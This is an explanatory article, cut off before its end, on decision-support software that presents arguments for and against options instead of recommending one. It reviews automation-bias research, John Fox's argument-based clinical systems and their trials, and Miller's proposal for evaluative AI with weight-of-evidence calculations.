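# Decision-support AI that argues for and against options and leaves the decision to people

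## Why a system might argue and leave the choice to a person

A decision-support system is software that helps a person decide but has no authority to decide itself. Doctors use such systems to choose treatments, employers to rank applicants, and courts to estimate whether a convict will reoffend. In the usual design, called recommendation-driven, the software recommends an option, sometimes with an explanation, and a person accepts or rejects it. In a smaller line of work, the software sets out arguments and evidence for and against each option, recommends none, and leaves the choice to the person. Its designers hope that people will then think for themselves and be able to answer for their decisions.

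When a pregnant woman has already had one caesarean, her obstetrician must advise either a second caesarean or a vaginal birth, which carries a risk that the old scar in the womb will tear during labour. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, put British hospital doctors through mock consultations on decisions of this kind, with actors as the patients. Software could handle the decision in three ways. It could decide and book the operation. It could display a recommendation, such as "recommend a caesarean section", and wait for the doctor to agree. Or it could list the arguments for and against each kind of birth without recommending either. The computer scientist Tim Miller, a critic of systems that recommend, calls this last design hypothesis-driven.

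An argument here is a reason for or against an option, made up of a claim and the evidence or rule that supports it. In the mock consultations, one obstetrician noted that the patient had a vertical scar from a birth at 26 weeks, and that doctors regard such a scar as ruling out a vaginal birth. The claim in this argument is that a vaginal birth is too dangerous for this woman, the evidence is her scar, and the rule is that women with vertical scars should not give birth vaginally. A doctor can dispute each part separately, for example by arguing that the scar is horizontal or that the rule has an exception that covers her.

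To check the facts behind an argument, the doctor needs an evidence trace, which is a link from the argument to the record, study or passage it rests on. Here the trace would lead to the surgeon's note of the first operation and to the guideline on scars. Without it, the doctor can judge whether the argument makes sense but has to trust its facts. A diabetes doctor in the same study complained about this, asking where the numbers on the screen came from and how they were derived. A trace only covers the arguments on the screen, so it can't help the doctor notice one that the software left out.

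### Automation bias, anchoring and overreliance

The worry about recommendations comes from research on how people behave when a machine offers them an answer. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, where people follow a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary information, and omission errors, where people overlook a problem because the system did not detect it.

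Skitka's team had 80 students run a simulated flight task in which they watched gauges and a map and responded to 100 events. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave directives for responding to them. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six directives that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. They knew that the instruments, unlike the aid, were always right. They also estimated the aid's reliability at about 81% when it was 94%, so blind faith is a poor explanation for what they did. The aid still helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for those without it.

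Anchoring and overreliance are related to automation bias but distinct from it. Anchoring is the influence of the first figure or answer a person sees on their later judgment. Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. Researchers therefore have to observe what people do. Counting how often people agree with the system is too crude, because they may have already reached the same answer themselves. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed the available measures and argue that a study must distinguish cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong. Rejecting correct advice is also a failure, called under-reliance. Of the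 22 experiments in their review, 20 tested novices, which is a reason to look closely at one that tested experts.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts, most of them with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimate beside each image. One common form of DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers called an estimate correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. They counted automation bias only when an expert had been correct alone but was wrong after seeing an incorrect AI estimate.

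The second round produced 560 estimates. In 67 of them, an expert crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. The study reports those 38 out of 560 as a 7% rate of automation bias.

That figure is a share of all 560 cases, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert had already been wrong alone. Automation bias could not occur in either group, so the rate must be higher among cases where a correct expert received wrong advice. However, the AI may have had little to do with some of the 38 cases. An expert's estimate can cross the 25% line without any advice when they look at the same image again after two weeks, and no comparison group repeated the task without help. With the AI, the experts' average distance from the true percentage still fell, from 13.6 points to 11.7 without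 a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with ten seconds per image. The time limit left the rate of automation bias at 7%, but the average error in the overturned cases was 28 points with the limit and 19 without it.

For anchoring, the researchers started from a standard measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. On a variant of this measure, the experts averaged 0.51. A statistical model of their final estimates gave similar results, with a weight of 0.55 on the expert's first estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. Moving about halfway towards a competent and independent adviser is sensible, so these results don't prove bad judgment.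 It is more troubling that poor advice also influenced the experts, though they could partly tell it from good advice. The AI's estimate carried a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and still 0.30 when it was further away.

Other experiments found much larger effects when they looked only at cases where the advice was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build the product's credibility, which probably strengthened the effect. *Automation bias in action*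 (2026) found omission errors in the same field, with mammogram readers performing worse when the AI failed to flag a cancer.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) note in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* that training people about automation bias, exposing them to the system's failures and prompting them to verify its output had all achieved little. More accurate software may even make the problem worse, because people check it less and are then less able to catch its rare mistakes. If neither working on the user nor lowering the error rate helps much, the remaining option is to change the form of help the system gives.

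### The reasons for withholding a recommendation

One reason is that people have to think to compare two opposed arguments, whereas a busy person can simply accept a single answer. Fregosi and Cabitza (2024), in *A Frictional Design Approach*, build on this idea with Judicial AI, a system that presents one argument for each of two possible verdicts, much as opposing lawyers would. They expect the effort of comparing the arguments to reduce automation bias and to preserve people's skills and their sense that the decision is theirs. The paper proposes an experiment but reports no results.

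The effort can be a drawback. Doctors in the study by Lawton and colleagues wanted short, relevant information, and found that too much of it took their attention away from the patient. Without a recommendation, people also lose whatever a good one would have contributed. In the pathology experiment, a system that gave no estimate could not have caused the 38 harmful reversals, but it also could not have prompted the 29 corrections in the same way. Whether it is better to withhold a recommendation depends on how often the system is right and on whether people can get the same benefit from its evidence.

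A person may also have information that the system lacks. The physicians Weinstein and Gurel (2026) write in *AI can’t answer this crucial question for patients* that AI may have more medical knowledge than any doctor but has far less knowledge of any patient. In the mock consultations, one obstetrician objected that the AI's advice took no account of the woman's trauma from her last delivery, which mattered to the choice. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) describe a system that recommends the best option based on its information, while the person has a further fact that, combined with that information, would show the recommendation to be terrible. The person sees only the recommendation, so they cannot make the connection. Arguments with traces would give them the system's information as well.

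This reason is a stronger argument for showing the evidence than for hiding the verdict, since a system could show the evidence and still give its verdict. People also do not always use the evidence they are given. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed physicians fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a treatment. The physicians had the information to detect the error but did not use it. In one of the two experiments, the treatment did not work for any of the patients, and the physicians failed to notice that too.

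Some medical choices depend on values, so more medical knowledge can't settle them. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, assembled 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable answers. In one, doctors must choose between holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily to protect them from harm and discharging them to respect their freedom. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of a panel of 25 physicians chose the same answer. The researchers also asked each of 12 language models about every case ten times, and 11 of the models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. How much a model's answers varied was almost unrelated to how much the physicians disagreed.

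Most of the models had priorities within the range found among the physicians, so the concern is more about scale than about unusual values. A patient who sees several doctors may hear several views, but everyone who consults the same model is likely to hear the same one. *Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) had already raised a related concern that the cancer treatment recommendations of IBM's Watson for Oncology could contain fixed, hidden value judgments. The dilemmas also give some reason to think that a system could present both sides without favouring one. The test forced the models to choose, but their explanations often included the values on both sides, which such a system would display.

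The last reason is accountability, the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) lists the obligation to justify one's conduct with good reasons as one of the main dimensions of responsibility. A doctor who can say only that the computer advised a caesarean has not met this obligation. American and European rules on human oversight draw on a similar idea when they make it matter whether a person really decided.

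The doctors in the mock consultations assumed they would be liable if a patient came to harm, whatever the software had advised, and Lawton and colleagues agree that British law probably makes them so. A doctor must justify rejecting a recommendation if things go wrong, but may also be blamed for following a bad one from software they had no part in designing. Of six arrangements, the doctors generally preferred one in which the system displayed relevant information, such as risk scores, and recommended nothing. Lawton and colleagues want hospitals to keep to tools of that kind until lawmakers reform product liability. The doctors' preference came from simulated consultations and is tied to current law, and it does not show whether patients would fare better. Accountability does not strictly require a system to withhold recommendations, either. Baum and colleagues start from the same duty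 but argue for a system that makes recommendations and gives its reasons.

### How arguments can steer

All of these reasons assume that a system without a recommendation leaves the choice more open, but it may not. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that software can shift attention, confidence and responsibility even where a person makes the final decision. A list of arguments can do this through the number, order and wording of its points. For the pregnant woman, the list might contain four points in favour of a caesarean and one against, or open with the torn scar and end with the easier recovery. It might give a risk as 1 birth in 200, or as 199 births in 200 without the injury. The doctor could follow every trace and find every statement true, yet still be steered by how the list was put together.

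A language model can argue for opposite decisions on the same facts, depending on whose view it is prompted to take. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes a researcher who gave GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, the case of a short boy with low growth hormone and no clear cause. The model recommended treatment when prompted to take the view of a specialist in children's hormones, but produced a scientifically grounded rationale for refusing it when prompted to take the view of a health insurer. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, citations, assertive phrasing and a confident tone also make a language model's output seem authoritative whether or not it is correct.

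Designers can guard against some of this. Fregosi and Cabitza planned an experiment on whether sentences from social media count as hate speech. The two arguments appear side by side in coloured boxes, and half of the participants see the sides swapped so that position cannot favour one verdict. Swapping the boxes does not correct for differences in the quality of the arguments, and Fregosi and Cabitza concede that the more convincing argument may be the wrong one.

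This sort of steering is also harder to detect than automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues could count 38 harmful reversals because the AI gave a number that was either right or wrong. A set of arguments doesn't include an answer that can be checked this way. Researchers who want to know whether the arguments influenced people have to vary them, or compare people who saw them with people who saw a recommendation or nothing, and look for a difference in what people chose.

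## Clinical systems that listed arguments for and against each treatment

The cognitive scientist John Fox and his colleagues began building software that listed arguments for doctors to consider in the 1980s at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund, a London research charity. Over the next two decades, they tested several systems with practising clinicians. In one experiment, the same doctors prescribed from a plain list of drugs, a ranked list, and a ranked list with reasons, which gives some indication of what the reasons contributed.

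*Recollections of John Fox* (Wyatt, 2022) describes the Oxford System of Medicine, an early project that Fox's team developed with Oxford University Press and three general practitioners. They wanted to store many thousands of medical facts separately from a handful of general rules for reasoning with them, so that the facts would be easier to maintain.

### Why Fox turned to arguments

Medical software could be built on decision theory. For each possible action, the software multiplies the probability of each outcome by its utility, a number for how good or bad the outcome is, and adds up the results. The best action is the one with the highest total. In *Qualitative frameworks for decision support*, Fox and Krause (1992) accepted that numerical programs often performed well when the numbers were available, but argued that in general medicine the numbers usually aren't available. Textbooks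 tend to describe a symptom as "common" or "typical" without giving a figure, researchers may need years to collect enough cases of a rare disease, and statistics from one clinic may not hold in another. Utilities are even harder to determine. A drug may be cheap, painless and easy to take at home, while surgery works more often, and there is no agreed scale for comparing these advantages.

Decision theory is also of little use until someone has worked out what needs deciding and what the options are, which is a large part of a doctor's skill. Fox and Krause were concerned about accountability too. A skilled supervisor should be able to step in before a mistake happens, and afterwards people must be able to find out why it happened and who was to blame. They thought most clinicians found probabilities and utilities too obscure for either purpose.

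The main alternative was the expert system, a program that applied "if… then…" rules taken from specialists. Rules were easier to write and read than tables of probabilities, but when no rule covered a case, the program's performance could collapse without the user noticing. Showing users the rule behind a piece of advice often explained little, because the rule did not include its justification. Fox and Krause's most serious objection was that expert systems were not based on a general theory of decisions, so nobody could predict how well they would work under difficult conditions.

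They also believed that exact numbers mattered less than people assumed. In a 1980 study, Fox and others had compared two programs on patients who each had one of five digestive conditions. One used symptom probabilities calculated from a patient database, and the other used crude rules such as "if the patient is elderly and has lost weight, then maybe cancer". Both were right about 70% of the time. A later study in gynaecology found that the two approaches gave different results only for rare diagnoses. That exception matters because doctors probably need the most help with diseases they seldom see.

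### From symptoms to a commitment

In *The CREDO stack*, Fox divides a clinical decision into six steps. An example from Fox and Krause can illustrate them. Fred Smith, a young patient, has stomach pain after meals and has lost weight.

1. The software forms beliefs about the patient, here his age and symptoms.
2. These beliefs raise a goal, which is to explain the symptoms.
3. The goal raises options. The software's medical knowledge suggests stomach cancer or a stomach ulcer. With only one possible explanation, there would be no decision to make.
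4. The software builds arguments for and against each option. Fred's youth counts against both diagnoses, but it supports a new one, an ulcer in the duodenum (the first part of the bowel), which is more common in young people. His normal appetite counts against cancer.
5. The software aggregates the arguments to put the options in order of preference.
6. The software or a person commits to an option. An endoscopy, in which a doctor looks at the stomach with a camera, finds nothing wrong. The software concludes that Fred has no organic disease and prescribes antacids.

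Fox and Krause express the building of an argument in logical notation:

Theory ∪ Data ⊢ (Proposition, Grounds)

The software combines general medical knowledge (the theory) with facts about the patient (the data) to derive a claim, and records the reasoning behind it (the grounds). Each argument only raises or lowers belief in the claim, whereas a single proof settles a claim in ordinary logic, so every new argument matters. The software can also hold an argument for cancer and another against it without contradicting itself. Because it records the grounds, it can build arguments about its own arguments, for example by casting doubt on an assumption behind one of them.

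Fox and Krause did not want the software to commit to an option just because it had the highest score. A chance run of findings can put one diagnosis ahead until the next test reverses the order. The software might wait until no outstanding test could change the ranking, or accept only a diagnosis that explains all the symptoms. Sometimes it does not need to choose between diagnoses. For example, the same drugs treat both kinds of ulcer. Fox and Krause had no general criterion for when a set of arguments is persuasive enough, and suspected that there may not be one.

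The software can also stop after building the arguments and leave the doctor to weigh them. Most of Fox's systems went at least as far as aggregating the arguments into an order of preference, which already amounts to a recommendation, even when the doctor makes the final commitment.

### Counting and weighting the arguments

The simplest way to aggregate arguments is to count them. Fox and Krause describe a method that scores each option by the share of its arguments that support it. *Argumentation in Decision Support for Medical Care Planning for Patients and Clinicians*, by Glasspool, Fox and colleagues, describes subtracting the number of arguments against an option from the number for it. It also allows each argument to have a weight between 0 and 1. The table applies all three ideas to Fred before his endoscopy, with invented weights in the last column.

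| Diagnosis | For | Against | Share in favour | For minus against | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach cancer | pain, weight loss | youth, normal appetite | 2 of 4 = 50% | 0 | (0.4 + 0.8) − (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.5 |
| Stomach ulcer | pain, weight loss | youth | 2 of 3 = 67% | 1 | (0.4 + 0.2) − 0.3 = 0.3 |
| Duodenal ulcer | youth | none | 1 of 1 = 100% | 1 | 0.2 |

Ranking by share puts the duodenal ulcer first, based on a single argument. Ranking by subtraction ties it with the stomach ulcer. Adding the weights, which treat weight loss as a strong sign of cancer, moves cancer from last place to first, although nothing about Fred has changed. The count also depends on how finely the author divides the arguments. Listing "has stomach pain" and "the pain follows meals" separately would give the stomach ulcer another point without any new evidence.

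Fox and Krause defended giving every argument equal weight by citing studies in which simple, unweighted rules did as well as precise calculations. Those studies mostly concern diagnosis, where a rule's answer can be checked against the correct one. They give weaker support for counting arguments about a treatment, because one argument may concern pain and another the length of the patient's life.

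Some arguments should outweigh any number of others. To allow for this, Fox, Black and colleagues, in *Towards a general model for argumentation services*, label arguments as confirming, supporting, opposing or excluding, and a confirming or excluding argument overrides the weaker kinds. If the probabilities are known, they can be used as the arguments' weights, and with a suitable rule for combining them the method becomes ordinary probability theory. Other researchers have since developed ways to calculate graded strengths for arguments that support and attack one another.

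### How PROforma encodes a decision

Fox's group turned the procedure into PROforma, a language for describing clinical work in a form a computer can run. PROforma has four kinds of task. An enquiry collects information, a decision chooses between options, an action does something such as sending a message, and a plan arranges other tasks in order. To write a decision, the author lists the options, writes logical rules that generate arguments for and against each one, and sets the conditions under which the software should recommend an option.

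A program called an engine then runs the description. According to *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, the engine tracks the patient's data and which tasks the clinicians have completed and which remain. The simplest display shows each decision as a page of options. The doctor can open an option to see its arguments, and open an argument to see its logic and the evidence behind it. Fox reports that many clinicians without programming experience have used PROforma to build working models of their own expertise.

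### Trials with doctors

CAPSULE, the first practical application, helped general practitioners choose drugs. *Evaluation of computer support for prescribing (CAPSULE) using simulated cases* (Walton, Gierl and colleagues, 1997) reports a test in which 42 general practitioners each prescribed for 36 simulated patients. For 12 patients, the doctors had an alphabetical list of drugs. For another 12, they had a short list of suggestions with the best at the top. For the remaining 12, they had the same short list and could open the reasons for each suggestion. For example, one drug was described as generic and recommended by the national formulary, but relatively expensive.

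With the alphabetical list, the doctors overlooked a cheaper, equally effective drug in a median of 50% of cases. The ranked list reduced this to 36%, and adding reasons left it almost unchanged at 35%. Prescribing scores, which measured agreement with an expert panel on a scale from 0 to 8, had a median of 6.0 with the alphabetical list, 6.8 with the ranked list and 6.7 with reasons added. In an earlier pilot, the average share of overlooked drugs fell from 20% to 12% when doctors had reasons, but the larger experiment did not confirm this benefit.

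The ranking therefore seems to have produced all of the measured benefit. However, 17 of the 42 doctors never opened the reasons, although doing so took only one click or keystroke, so the result does not prove that arguments are useless. Only 5 of the 41 doctors interviewed found the reasons helpful. Because of a design mistake, one set of cases appeared much more often with reasons than without, but Walton and colleagues concluded that this had not biased the results.

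RAGs (Risk Assessment in Genetics) drew a family tree from the details the doctor entered, assessed the woman's risk of inherited breast and ovarian cancer, and suggested what to do next. For *Computer support for recording and interpreting family histories* (1999), Emery, Walton and colleagues filmed 15 general practitioners using it in consultations with actors. As they typed, the doctors tended to stop thinking about what the information meant, so the result surprised them. When "High risk" appeared, they commonly panicked and wanted to turn the screen away from the patient. Many struggled to find the program's reasons in the report, but those who found them used them to regain control of the consultation and reassure the patient.

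*Computer support for interpreting family histories of breast and ovarian cancer* (Emery, Walton and colleagues, 2000) compared RAGs with pen and paper and with Cyrillic, a program that calculated a woman's risk but did not advise on what to do. Each of 36 general practitioners managed six simulated cases with each method. They made a median of six appropriate decisions out of six with RAGs, and three with each of the other methods. RAGs took a median of 178 seconds per case, compared with 124 for pen and paper and 203 for Cyrillic.

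Of the 36 doctors in this study, 33 (92%) preferred RAGs overall. Fox and his co-authors later cited the study as showing that 93% preferred the "argument based presentation". But the programs also differed in how easy they were to use and whether they gave advice, so the preference can't be credited to the arguments. Emery and colleagues themselves thought the advice was the most important difference.

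They also found that doctors rarely ignored the advice from RAGs, and that most of the wrong decisions made with it came from data-entry errors. This suggests that doctors sometimes mistyped data and then followed the bad advice that resulted. Together with the earlier finding that doctors stopped thinking about what they typed, this looks a lot like automation bias, even though the program gave reasons.

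The Triple Assessment Decision Support system (TADS) covered a longer stretch of care, helping clinicians assess women with suspected breast cancer through four decisions: how high the genetic risk was, which scans to order, what kind of biopsy to take, and whether to refer, monitor or discharge the patient. Patkar, Hurt and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services*, tested it with 24 breast clinicians. Each clinician took five simulated patients through all four decisions with TADS and five without it, giving 120 patient journeys in each condition.

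| Journeys with at least one departure from the guidelines | Without support | With support |
|---|---|---|
| Any departure | 60 of 120 | 16 of 120 |
| Potentially harmful departure | 16 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| Potentially harmful, and patient already discharged | 10 of 120 | 1 of 120 |

The potentially harmful mistakes included failing to biopsy a lump because the scans looked normal. These are large differences, but TADS also put green ticks beside the options it recommended and red crosses beside those it advised against. Clinicians could choose whether to open the arguments. Without support, they saw the same options with no marks. The experiment compared giving clinicians both recommendations and reasons with giving them neither, so it cannot separate the effect of the reasons from that of the ticks and crosses.

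Another limitation is that CAPSULE and TADS were both built to reproduce an expert panel's answers to the test cases exactly, and the researchers then judged the clinicians against the same panel. A clinician who followed every TADS recommendation without reading the arguments would have had a perfect record. Because the advice was never wrong by the panel's standard, neither experiment could show whether the arguments helped clinicians catch bad advice.

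### REACT and planning with patients

REACT came much closer to leaving the choice open. Glasspool and colleagues designed it for decisions such as those facing a woman with a mutation in the BRCA1 gene, which gives her a high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. She may consider regular screening, preventive drugs, or surgery to remove her breasts or ovaries, and the best choice depends partly on whether she wants children. She and her counsellor place possible actions on a timeline. As they move the actions around, the software redraws a graph of her risk, warns of conflicts between actions, and displays arguments for and against each one without recommending any.

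Each argument in REACT has a condition that makes it appear, a label, a text, and links to supporting evidence. The label is "for", "against", or, if the information does not clearly favour either side, "neutral". For example, if pregnancy appears anywhere in the plan, the software shows "Pregnancy reduces risk of ovarian cancer" as an argument in its favour. An argument can also change the risk graph.

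Eight genetic counsellors at Guy's Hospital in London each counselled two actors playing women with a high-risk mutation, using REACT with one of them. Most had been sceptical of computers in counselling, but afterwards seven of the eight were very positive about using REACT. They liked having the arguments as points for discussion, though they worried about how much information to give patients and whether patients would understand the graphs. The study did not measure whether the women's choices were better thought out or closer to what they wanted.

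REACT also shows how a system can steer people without recommending anything. Glasspool and colleagues discuss infertility as an argument against removing a younger woman's ovaries. Labelling it "against" assumes that she wants more children. If she doesn't, infertility may not matter to her, or may even be an advantage. They proposed storing the medical fact separately from the judgment that it is bad, so that the software could fit the argument to the woman's preferences. The graph may also steer her. In their example, it shows the risk of dying from breast cancer, so the line falls when she adds a preventive operation, while the loss of fertility appears only as text.

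### What became of the approach

In *PROforma guidelines and care pathways*, Fox, Patkar and colleagues (2006) count eight quantitative evaluations, all with significant positive results. In one, clinicians treating childhood leukaemia departed from the treatment protocol on 37% of occasions without the software and never with it. If each of the eight results had been equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of all eight being positive would have been 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. This is good evidence that the systems improved performance on the measures used. But several systems also ranked options or gave advice, so the figure is only weak evidence about what the arguments contributed.

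Most of the evidence also came from simulated or past cases. Fox and colleagues considered the strongest exception to be a trial of Retrogram, which again gave doctors recommendations, this time on drugs for patients with HIV. Giving doctors genotype information lowered the amount of virus in patients' blood, and many more patients reached the target level when Retrogram interpreted that information and advised on treatment.

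Adoption was slower than the trials might suggest. In *Delivering clinical decision support services*, Fox, Glasspool and colleagues (2010) grouped the systems in a review of medical decision support by function. Of the 41 that monitored patients or gave alerts and reminders, 30 had shown significant benefits, but only 2 of the 7 that helped to frame or make decisions had done so. They took this to mean that the field was still learning to build systems of the second, more ambitious kind. They also mentioned practical obstacles, such as fitting the software into existing standards and finding reliable ways to capture medical knowledge.

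PROforma reached routine use. A commercial version supported a symptom checker for patients of the British National Health Service and a national programme for general practitioners in New Zealand, which covered common conditions such as childhood asthma. An earlier paper by Fox, also titled *The CREDO stack*, describes another system for hospital teams treating breast cancer. Its recommendations followed best practice significantly more often than the teams did alone.

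During the COVID-19 pandemic, Fox's group built Pathfinder, a demonstration system for diagnosing and treating the disease. Pathfinder was technically able to make decisions itself, but its designers had it recommend options for a person to approve. It had not been tried on patients when Fox described it, but a company using PROforma had a COVID-19 assessment system in routine use in the emergency department of a Liverpool hospital.

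Other researchers had meanwhile begun applying a different theory of argument to the same kind of problem. In 2018, *Towards an Argumentation System for Supporting Patients in Self-Managing their Chronic Conditions*, by Kökciyan, Sassoon and colleagues, presented the design of CONSULT, a system meant to help stroke patients control their blood pressure. In the paper's example, a 52-year-old patient called Eric would rather change his lifestyle, while his doctor prefers to prescribe a drug. CONSULT builds an argument for each treatment that the national guidelines allow, then checks whether the treatment has already failed for this patient, whether it has caused him side effects, and whether an equivalent treatment costs less. If the answer to any of these is yes, CONSULT drops the argument before considering anyone's preferences.

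CONSULT looks for arguments that survive every attack by the others, rather than counting the arguments that remain. In one dialogue, the doctor says that tests show Eric has had a mini-stroke, and Eric replies that he cannot have had one because he did not feel it. Each argument attacks the other, so CONSULT accepts neither and has nothing to recommend. It needs a further argument about which of the two to prefer. If that argument favours the doctor, CONSULT accepts the doctor's claim and rejects Eric's. It then recommends whatever the surviving arguments support, so its advice can depend on whose preference it puts first.

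## Evaluative AI, a proposal to show evidence for every option and recommend none

Most of the systems that Fox's group built ended by ranking the options or recommending one. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven Decision Support*, argued that software for important decisions should usually do neither. Miller was responding to explainable AI, a field that develops ways to show people why a model produced an output. Researchers had hoped that people who saw the reasons for a recommendation would know when to follow it, but in several experiments most people paid the reasons little attention. In Miller's alternative, a hypothesis-driven design called evaluative AI, people choose which options to see evidence about.

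Miller illustrates the difference with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. The survey did not test which friend leads people to better decisions.

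### Miller's criteria for good decision support

Miller proposes six things that good decision-support software should help people do. Five come from a list of issues that the decision researchers Yates and Potworowski think every decision raises. Miller adds the sixth, understanding the software itself. The table gives Miller's scores for four existing approaches and for evaluative AI. For outcomes and their likelihood, "partly" means the software covers only the option it recommends.

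| The software helps people to… | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with explanation | Interpretable model | Cognitive forcing | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| find options and narrow them down | no | no | no | partly | yes |
| identify the possible outcomes | partly | partly | partly | partly | yes |
| judge which outcomes are likely | partly | partly | partly | partly | yes |
| see what matters to those affected | no | no | no | no | no |
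| make trade-offs between options | no | partly | no | partly | yes |
| understand the software and its failures | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A bare recommendation can still be useful. If it matches what a doctor already thought, the doctor becomes more confident, and if it doesn't, the doctor may think again. But it gives no further help, and the doctor has little besides their own expertise and the software's overall accuracy to judge it by.

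Adding an explanation lets the doctor check the software's reasons. Some explanations also answer questions such as "why melanoma and not a harmless mole?", which is why Miller gives this approach partial credit for trade-offs. However, these explanations always support the recommended option, so they don't help a doctor compare two other diagnoses.

An interpretable model uses a few factors that interact in simple ways, so people can follow how it reaches its output. Some researchers think people should use only such models for high-stakes decisions. Miller accepts that they are easier to understand, but points out that the doctor still has to work out the case for every other option without help.

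Cognitive forcing makes people think before they see the recommendation. The software may ask for their own decision first, make them wait, or show the recommendation only on request. Miller reports that in experiments these methods slightly reduced overreliance but did not significantly improve people's performance, and participants liked them least of the designs they tried. Miller objects that the software still makes a case for only one option.

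Evaluative AI gets the best scores, but Miller chose the criteria, and none of them measures whether people make the right decision. Software with poor evidence could meet most of them. Evaluative AI also fails the criterion about what matters to the people affected, which is often the hardest part of choices like the caesarean.

### How a doctor would use it

Miller's main argument for evaluative AI is that it fits how people already make decisions. When something puzzles us, we think of possible explanations, look for evidence that supports or undermines each one, and settle on the one that fits best. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this abductive reasoning. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues found that experts use intuition to pick a few likely options, then examine them one at a time. Good experts look for evidence for and against each option. A recommendation interrupts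 this process by adding a second puzzle. A doctor, for example, then has to work out why the software made its recommendation as well as what is causing the patient's symptoms.

Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, which may belong to any of seven categories. The tool highlights the three it rates most likely, without showing which it rates highest. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's colour, its position on the back, the scarring and the occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis. It lists the lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then examine the other diagnoses the same way before deciding.

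The tool still influences the doctor by highlighting three of the seven diagnoses. If the correct one is among the other four, the doctor is less likely to consider it. Miller also mentions showing a probability for each option, but warns that people might then fixate on the most probable one, much as they do with a recommendation.

### Adding up the weight of evidence

Miller's proposal leaves open how the software should work out what counts for or against an option. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *From Evidence to Decision*, used a measure called the weight of evidence:

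weight of evidence = log (probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the finding if it is false)

A positive weight counts for the hypothesis and a negative one against it. A finding that is equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true has a weight of 0. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the software can add up the weights of several findings.

Suppose a doctor is considering whether a patient has a certain disease. One finding has a probability of 0.6 if the patient has the disease and 0.2 if not. A second has a probability of 0.3 if the patient has the disease and 0.6 if not. With natural logarithms, the weights are:

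- First finding: log (0.6 ÷ 0.2) = log 3 = 1.10
- Second finding: log (0.3 ÷ 0.6) = log 0.5 = −0.69
- Total: 1.10 − 0.69 = 0.41

The evidence as a whole favours the disease. To find its probability, the doctor also needs the prior odds, which are the odds before either finding. If one in five similar patients has the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 4, and their logarithm is −1.39. Adding the evidence gives −1.39 + 0.41 = −0.98, or odds of 3 to 8. The probability is therefore 3 ÷ 11, or about 27%.

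The findings have raised the probability from 20% to 27%, but the patient still probably doesn't have the disease. A screen that showed only the two weights would still show a net balance in favour of the diagnosis. A doctor who read the weights correctly could choose the wrong diagnosis by picking the one with the strongest evidence and forgetting how rare it was.

Adding the weights is also valid only if the findings are independent, both among patients with the disease and among patients without it. If the second finding were the first one recorded under another name, the doctor would learn nothing new from it, and the correct probability would be 43%. Adding the weight of 1.10 twice would give 69%. Real findings rarely overlap this much, but they often overlap partly. For example, an old house is more likely to have a poor kitchen, so a system that counts both against a high price may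 count some of the same evidence twice.

### Testing it on house prices

Le and colleagues tested the method with 302 people recruited online, who judged whether each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, had a low, medium or high price. Participants saw six features of each house, such as its age, location and quality of construction, and divided 100 points among the three price ranges according to how likely each one was. The researchers chose the houses so that the model's prediction was wrong for half of them.

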